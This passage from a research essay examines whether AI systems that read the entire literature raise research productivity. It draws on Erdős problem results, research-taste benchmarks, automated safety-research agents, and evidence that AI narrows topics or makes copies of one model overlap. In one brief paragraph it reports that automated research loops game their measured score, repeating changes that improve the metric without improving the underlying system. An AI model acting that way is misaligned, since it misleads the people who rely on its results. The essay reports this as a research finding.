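Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on the same task, and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher.

The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in far greater numbers than people can, not as a direct contest.

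A smaller experiment in the same work is more informative about the absorption view. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy task with parts of the system removed. Without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4 per cent. When the agents could no longer read each other's results, the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. If the first difference is real, a survey of earlier work made the same agents about 40 per cent more productive. This is a level effect, and learning anything about the exponent would require giving the agents surveys of literatures of different sizes.

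The agents mostly used what they read to refine established approaches. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed one earlier paper. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score on sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas, with no loss on the main score. In a broader audit of behaviour, however, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking.

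### Choosing what to try

The agents could test their guesses in half an hour, but some research directions take years to test, so researchers have to judge in advance which to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make this kind of judgement, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals and discussed their disagreements, and the test keeps only pairs with a clear difference in score. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers had scored higher in 60 per cent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would reach 77 per cent.

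With so few pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The human standard is also shaky, since researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before they talked. Still, the low scores cast doubt on the hope that a model that has read everything will know which distant ideas are worth pursuing.

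Results were much more favourable in another test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each task to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This advantage in computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by the final score a model reaches, progress has been steady, with a doubling time of more than 14 months.

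The two tests differ mainly in feedback. Models in TasteVal can correct a bad choice after the first experiment, while those in TASTE judge only once. Current systems therefore seem to succeed in research more through fast trial and error than by predicting what will work. Fast trial and error raises the output of a given laboratory, so it belongs in research effort or in δ in the idea production function. It also works best where testing takes little time and money.

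### A backlog of missed connections

If the absorption view is right about the unit distance problem, and the proof depended on a reader who knew both fields, the lack of such a reader might have delayed it for a long time. Golod and Shafarevich published their theorem in 1964, and the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gets the number systems it needs from results of that period. The central ingredient had therefore been in print for about 60 years. The literature grew enormously in that time, but the connection did not become much easier to see.

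A reader who comes to the literature after decades of specialisation may find many such connections at once. Suppose people have missed 1,000 of them in a field, new papers add 20 more each year, and an AI system finds half of those available every year. It makes 500 discoveries in its first year, 260 in the second and 50 in the fifth. By the tenth year the number is down to 21, close to the long-run rate of 20. Most of the early discoveries come from the backlog, so somebody who saw only the first two years would mistake a one-off gain for a lasting change in research.

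φ depends on the long-run rate at which the literature adds new connections. Wide reading brings a lasting benefit if the number added each year doubles when the literature doubles. If that number stays at 20, a system that reads everything will eventually have little advantage left, even if its advantage is large at first.

When Bloom began his list in 2023, he hoped that modern techniques would dispose of the more obscure problems and leave a core of hard and interesting ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on that core. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, all of them open in August 2026. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, while 172 attempts at most of the remaining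 problems failed.

So the easier problems may be running out first, as the fishing-out view would predict. But Bloom chose these problems for their difficulty, and a low score on hard problems is weak evidence of how fast the supply is shrinking. Models also face the added obstacle of writing their proofs in Lean. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

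A backlog can also gain new entries as researchers work through it, because one connection can lead to others. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. Such follow-on results would keep the yearly number of discoveries higher than if researchers were only clearing a fixed backlog.

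### More effort and better reasoning

Clearing a backlog is one explanation for the burst. Another is that the problems received far more attention, which means a much larger L. Litt points out that people usually pick a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best AI results have come from working through entire lists of problems. If experts spent a day on each problem on a list, they might also solve quite a few.

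The cost per solution is much higher when failed attempts are included. Astra's successful attempts at the FrontierMath problems cost between $47 and $1,384 each. The full benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, or more than $44,000 each. The $2,000 for OpenAI's ten results in August covers only the problems in the announcement, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

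Better reasoning could also explain the burst, without any change in how models use the literature. The table compares four large attempts to solve lists of open problems.

| Date in 2026 | System | Problems tried | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | A Google DeepMind agent | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 2.9% |
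| October | An unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 problems from many fields | 372, including partial progress | 9.3% |

The lists differ in difficulty and the last row counts partial progress, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, if the same system had been working through a fixed backlog, its success should have fallen over time, whereas newer systems had more success. They could probably make progress on problems that earlier models couldn't. If so, the size of the backlog depends on the system searching it, and each new model may find a new backlog.

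Growth in the literature can't have contributed much to the rise in the table's success rate. The literature grows by 8.5 per cent a year, so it grew by about 6 per cent between January and October. Even with an access elasticity of 1, that would make a given system only 6 per cent more productive, while the success rate rose about 16-fold. The rise must have come almost entirely from level changes, greater effort and differences between the lists. Nine months is too short a period to estimate φ.

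### Patterns that would tell them apart

Several years of records could separate the explanations, provided that somebody keeps one model unchanged and runs it again from time to time.

| Explanation | What one unchanged model would find for a given budget | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | A great deal on the first pass through a field, then much less | Old problems fall more easily than new ones of similar difficulty |
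| More effort | About the same each time, or less | Total results follow spending |
| Better reasoning | About the same, while newer models find more | Newer models also do better on problems that need no distant literature |
| Higher exponent | More when it has a newer library, on the same problems | The gain keeps growing as the library grows |

These patterns will overlap in real data, and people are also changing what they do. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI can now solve them. If the number of results on Bloom's list falls in a few years, the cause could be fewer people working on the problems, fewer problems within reach, or both.

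The best test of the exponent is to give the same model libraries from different dates. Epoch AI already has most of what this requires, because its benchmark gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers and no internet access. Researchers could test one model with the collection as it stood in 2006 and then as it stood in 2026. With growth of 8.5 per cent a year, the later library would be about five times as large. If output rises in proportion to usable knowledge, an access elasticity of 1 should make the model about five times as productive with the later library. An elasticity of 0.5 would make it 2.3 times as productive, and an elasticity of 0 would make no difference. Because the problems stay the same, fishing-out can't distort the comparison.

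The main difficulty is that a current model has absorbed much of the later literature in training, so withholding the papers does not remove that knowledge. A proper test would need models trained only on text from before 2006, but far too little of that text exists to make them as capable as today's. An easier test would use papers published after a model's training ended. The library would then grow by much less, perhaps 8.5 per cent in a year, and the largest effect to expect would be about the same size. Detecting it would take thousands of problems, such as the list OpenAI used in October.

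## Whether AI readers would narrow research

Wider reading by AI systems could be harmful, not just useless, if they filter out knowledge that people would later have needed, or if thousands of copies of one model read the same papers and have the same ideas. Filtering would change how much researchers get from the stock of knowledge, while overlap between copies would lower λ, the parallel-effort exponent.

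### Condensing knowledge for human researchers

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research as two steps. AI condenses existing knowledge into "refined knowledge", and people recombine this into new technologies. More refined knowledge gives people more to combine, but beyond some point it overloads them.

In the model, refined knowledge is the stock of knowledge divided by the efficiency of the AI, so better AI leaves people with less to read. Research productivity rises with refined knowledge and then falls. Rearranged around its highest point, the formula is

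research productivity = peak × exp(−b [ln(x / x_best)]²)

where x is the amount of refined knowledge, x_best is the amount people can use best, and b sets how quickly productivity falls on either side. The table uses an illustrative b of 0.5 and assumes that knowledge rises one for one with technology. Each row doubles the efficiency of the AI while the stock of knowledge stays the same.

| Refined knowledge, as a multiple of the best amount | Research productivity, as a share of the peak | φ with AI held constant |
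|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | −0.39 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 1.69 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 2.39 |

The first two doublings relieve overloaded researchers, but the next two remove material they could have used. The exponent φ rises across all four doublings, because an addition to knowledge helps people more when they have less of it. AI that condenses too much could therefore raise φ while lowering research output.

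Mi and colleagues give an example of what filtering might lose. Engineers designed groove patterns for space shuttle runways, and similar grooves later made highways safer. An AI tool built for road engineers might have discarded the runway research as irrelevant.

In this model, knowledge and AI both keep growing in the long run, and technology's growth rate is proportional to the rate of AI progress. If AI becomes 2 per cent more efficient each year, technology in the table's example also grows by 2 per cent a year. Faster AI progress always raises long-run growth, but it can raise or lower research productivity. Productivity rises if there is too little refined knowledge or too much. It falls if the amount is just below the best level, a range Mi and colleagues call the AI trap.

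The trap arises because faster growth makes people expect to be richer later, so they need a higher return before they give up consumption for research today. When refined knowledge is scarce, faster AI progress raises the return on research by more than enough to meet this requirement. Near the peak it doesn't, and the return matches what people require only once refined knowledge becomes scarcer and each addition is worth more. Mi and colleagues describe the trap as a waste of social intelligence. But they solve for the path that a planner would choose to maximise people's welfare, so avoiding the trap would leave people in the model worse off.

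The model doesn't cover AI that recombines ideas itself, which is left to future work. A machine that never became overloaded would not need to condense anything, so the trap would disappear. Without the overload term, φ is above 1 and growth explodes even with a fixed number of researchers. That isn't a credible forecast, because the model omits fishing-out and only overload holds growth back. AI would probably still face some overload. Language models lose accuracy on long texts, and agents summarise their past steps to save room, so they too can discard something they later need.

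### Shorter rewards for distant ideas

Companies might choose narrower research even if AI discarded nothing. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often, but success brings a larger advance and a larger profit, which lasts until another firm's innovation replaces the first.

In the model, AI helps most with combining distant ideas. At the baseline values, when people do all the work, combining ideas two units apart succeeds 14 per cent as often as combining the nearest ideas. If AI did all the work, it would succeed 51 per cent as often. But a distant combination also creates more opportunities for rivals, who can use the same AI. Each extra unit of distance multiplies the number of firms doing follow-up research by 2.7, so the most radical innovators lose their profits soonest.

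In the baseline simulation, firms aim for increasingly distant ideas until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, and then for nearer ones. Knowledge growth still keeps rising because innovations arrive more often. Heavy automation slows growth only in a second simulation, where each unit of distance multiplies the number of rivals by 28. In that simulation, distance peaks when AI does about 25 per cent of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 per cent.

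This reversal happens only if distant combinations create more openings than near ones. Otherwise, even with faster competition, firms in the model would aim at least as far as before with each increase in automation. The argument also depends on innovators losing out when others build on their work. That is plausible for a company with a product to sell, but mathematicians usually gain when others build on their work.

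The model assumes φ equals 1, so narrower research lowers the growth rate without changing φ. If the openings from distant ideas accumulated, narrower research could lower φ as well, because cautious research would replenish those openings more slowly. The model leaves out this accumulation for simplicity.

Other theories have the opposite turning point. In two models by the economist Joshua Gans, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, moderately capable AI encourages incremental work, and only highly capable AI leads scientists towards more novel research.

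### Narrower topics in published research

The largest body of data comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify papers that applied AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

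The researchers measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers with similar titles and abstracts lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, and measured the distance from each group's centre to its most remote paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers.

The 4.63 per cent figure compares two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Adding them doesn't reduce the range of the rest, unless their authors would otherwise have written more varied papers.

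Hao and colleagues also found 22 per cent less follow-on engagement with papers that used AI. Follow-on engagement measures how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. For example, ten such papers form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs contain a citation for a non-AI paper, about seven would for an AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that people crowd around popular results without building on each other's work. But the papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics, by about 3.5 per cent, than those that cite a non-AI paper.

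None of these figures shows for certain what AI causes, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. In the career data, a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper, so prolific authors have more chances to become users. If every paper had a 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, an author of 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance of counting as a user, compared with 7 per cent for an author of 10, even if AI made no difference to anyone's output. AI users' advantage persists among scientists with similar early careers, which makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

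The study also has little evidence on AI systems that read the literature. Its generative AI era begins in 2023, and the results for that era are preliminary, though they also show narrowing. The most common methods in the study included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data. Hao and colleagues link the narrowing to data availability, because AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. A language model can generate an idea without a large dataset, although testing the idea may require one.

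A tool that creates data can widen research instead. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after the release of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between AI users and other scientists, because one release changed what everybody knew about certain proteins. Early-stage drug development has not yet shifted in the same way.

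There is also evidence that papers using AI are more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed over a million papers from 2004 to 2024 and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for novelty and impact combined. This too is a correlation, and it doesn't contradict the narrower range of topics. If a hundred biologists each apply the same neural network to a problem where nobody had used one, every paper contains a new combination of method and problem, but the hundred papers resemble each other.

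### Different readers, similar ideas

A more direct test is to give models the same reading as people and compare their ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each, they collected four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers to nine language models and asked each model for a new idea.

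About 12 per cent of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 per cent of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The models' results resemble what we would expect from a well-read researcher under the absorption view, but the papers on each list were already closely related, and proposing to combine papers is a safe response to almost any reading list. The human authors more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one.

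Giving two of the models whole papers instead of abstracts didn't make their ideas more varied, and moved them slightly further from the human pattern. Letting the same two models reason for longer raised the share of connecting ideas from 50 to 71 per cent in one and from 52 to 59 per cent in the other. The models came from different developers, but their ideas resembled each other's more than they resembled the human ones.

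The comparison favours people, because their ideas had survived months of work and peer review while the models had one attempt. None of the nine models was among the best of late 2026. The tests in which models read more fully or reasoned for longer used two of the smaller models and added detail about the same papers, so these tests don't show what happens when a model has more papers to choose from.

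Outside science, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that ideas from language models were less diverse than human ones, though some came from models as old as GPT-3. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), frontier agents worked on two research questions that people had already studied. Both original authors noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. The agents also committed to unpromising approaches too early, even though their instructions set a minimum time for exploration. Agents like these might repeat the early stages of human research as well as each other's work.

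### The cost of overlap

The burden of knowledge has one benefit, because it makes researchers specialise, and specialists who learn different things have different ideas. A machine that removes the burden also removes this unplanned division of labour. In the combinatorial model, a team is less productive when its members know the same things.

Suppose a field has 1,000 promising directions and each human specialist picks one at random. Copies of one AI model also pick at random, but only from the 50 that the model favours.

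| Number of researchers | Different directions tried by specialists | Different directions tried by copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 95 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 50 |

With ten researchers, the overlap hardly matters. With 100, hiring 1 per cent more specialists adds 0.95 per cent more directions, while running 1 per cent more copies adds only 0.31 per cent. These percentages are the values of λ in this example. With 1,000 copies, λ is almost zero.

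A fall in λ can cancel the benefit of better reading, because long-run growth is proportional to λ divided by β, the difficulty parameter. With the economy-wide β of 3.1 and a λ of 0.75, a rise of 0.5 in the access elasticity a would lower β to 2.6, but growth would be no higher if λ also fell to 0.63. In software, the same rise would halve β from 1 to 0.5, and halving λ would cancel the gain. With a λ of 0.31, though, even fully automated software research would fade instead of accelerating.

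There is some evidence that copies overlap in this way. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) found that parallel copies of a search agent tend to begin with nearly identical queries, then retrieve much of the same evidence and fail on the same questions. But small differences can grow. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs of one model started from the same state on the same task and got stuck at very different scores. Each run mostly kept refining one kind of solution, so running more copies still brought more variety.

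### Keeping copies apart

The simplest remedy is to give each copy a different starting direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. The copies shared their findings on a forum. Without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few kinds of method. When each copy had its own direction, they kept exploring more widely, improved faster and reached a better final score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the directions were deliberately vague. For example, one copy was told to try tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another to think about giving some training examples more weight.

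A later experiment did not reproduce the benefit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the agents that outdid 28 safety researchers, compared teams of five agents given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones. Teams given five ideas searched more widely at first, with a variety of methods equivalent to using about 3.7 kinds equally often, compared with 2.8 for teams given a shared idea. This advantage disappeared after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all the teams used the equivalent of only 1.3 kinds. The teams given no human idea finished with the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

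Convergence can be reasonable, since agents that can see which methods work should spend more time on them. None of the teams in the experiment stayed varied, so it can't show whether a varied team would have done better. The danger is that agents settle on whatever raises the score. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes automated research loops that keep making the same few kinds of change because these reliably improve the measured result, sometimes without improving the underlying system.

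Varying what the copies read has also helped. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* generated more first queries than it needed and chose those that differed most from one another before any copy began its search. With the same amount of computing, this raised scores by five to seven percentage points on questions that require facts from several documents. One could go further and give each copy a different part of the literature, as training does for human researchers. But each copy would then have less to combine, losing some of the access that made AI readers attractive.

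Mixing models from different companies seems less promising. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from several providers proposed similar solutions, mostly digital and technological ones, even with prompts meant to make them more creative. This fits the resemblance Chen, Zhao and Cohan found between two model families. Models trained on much the same text may differ too little to work like a group of specialists.

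Overlap of this kind lowers λ. It would also lower φ only if it got worse as the literature grew, which could happen if AI systems wrote much of what later models learn from. *Beneath the Diff* cites research on models trained on their own output, which still varies on the surface but has fewer underlying patterns. If that happened to science, the number of papers would grow faster than the number of different ideas in them, and a machine that read every paper would gain less and less from each one.
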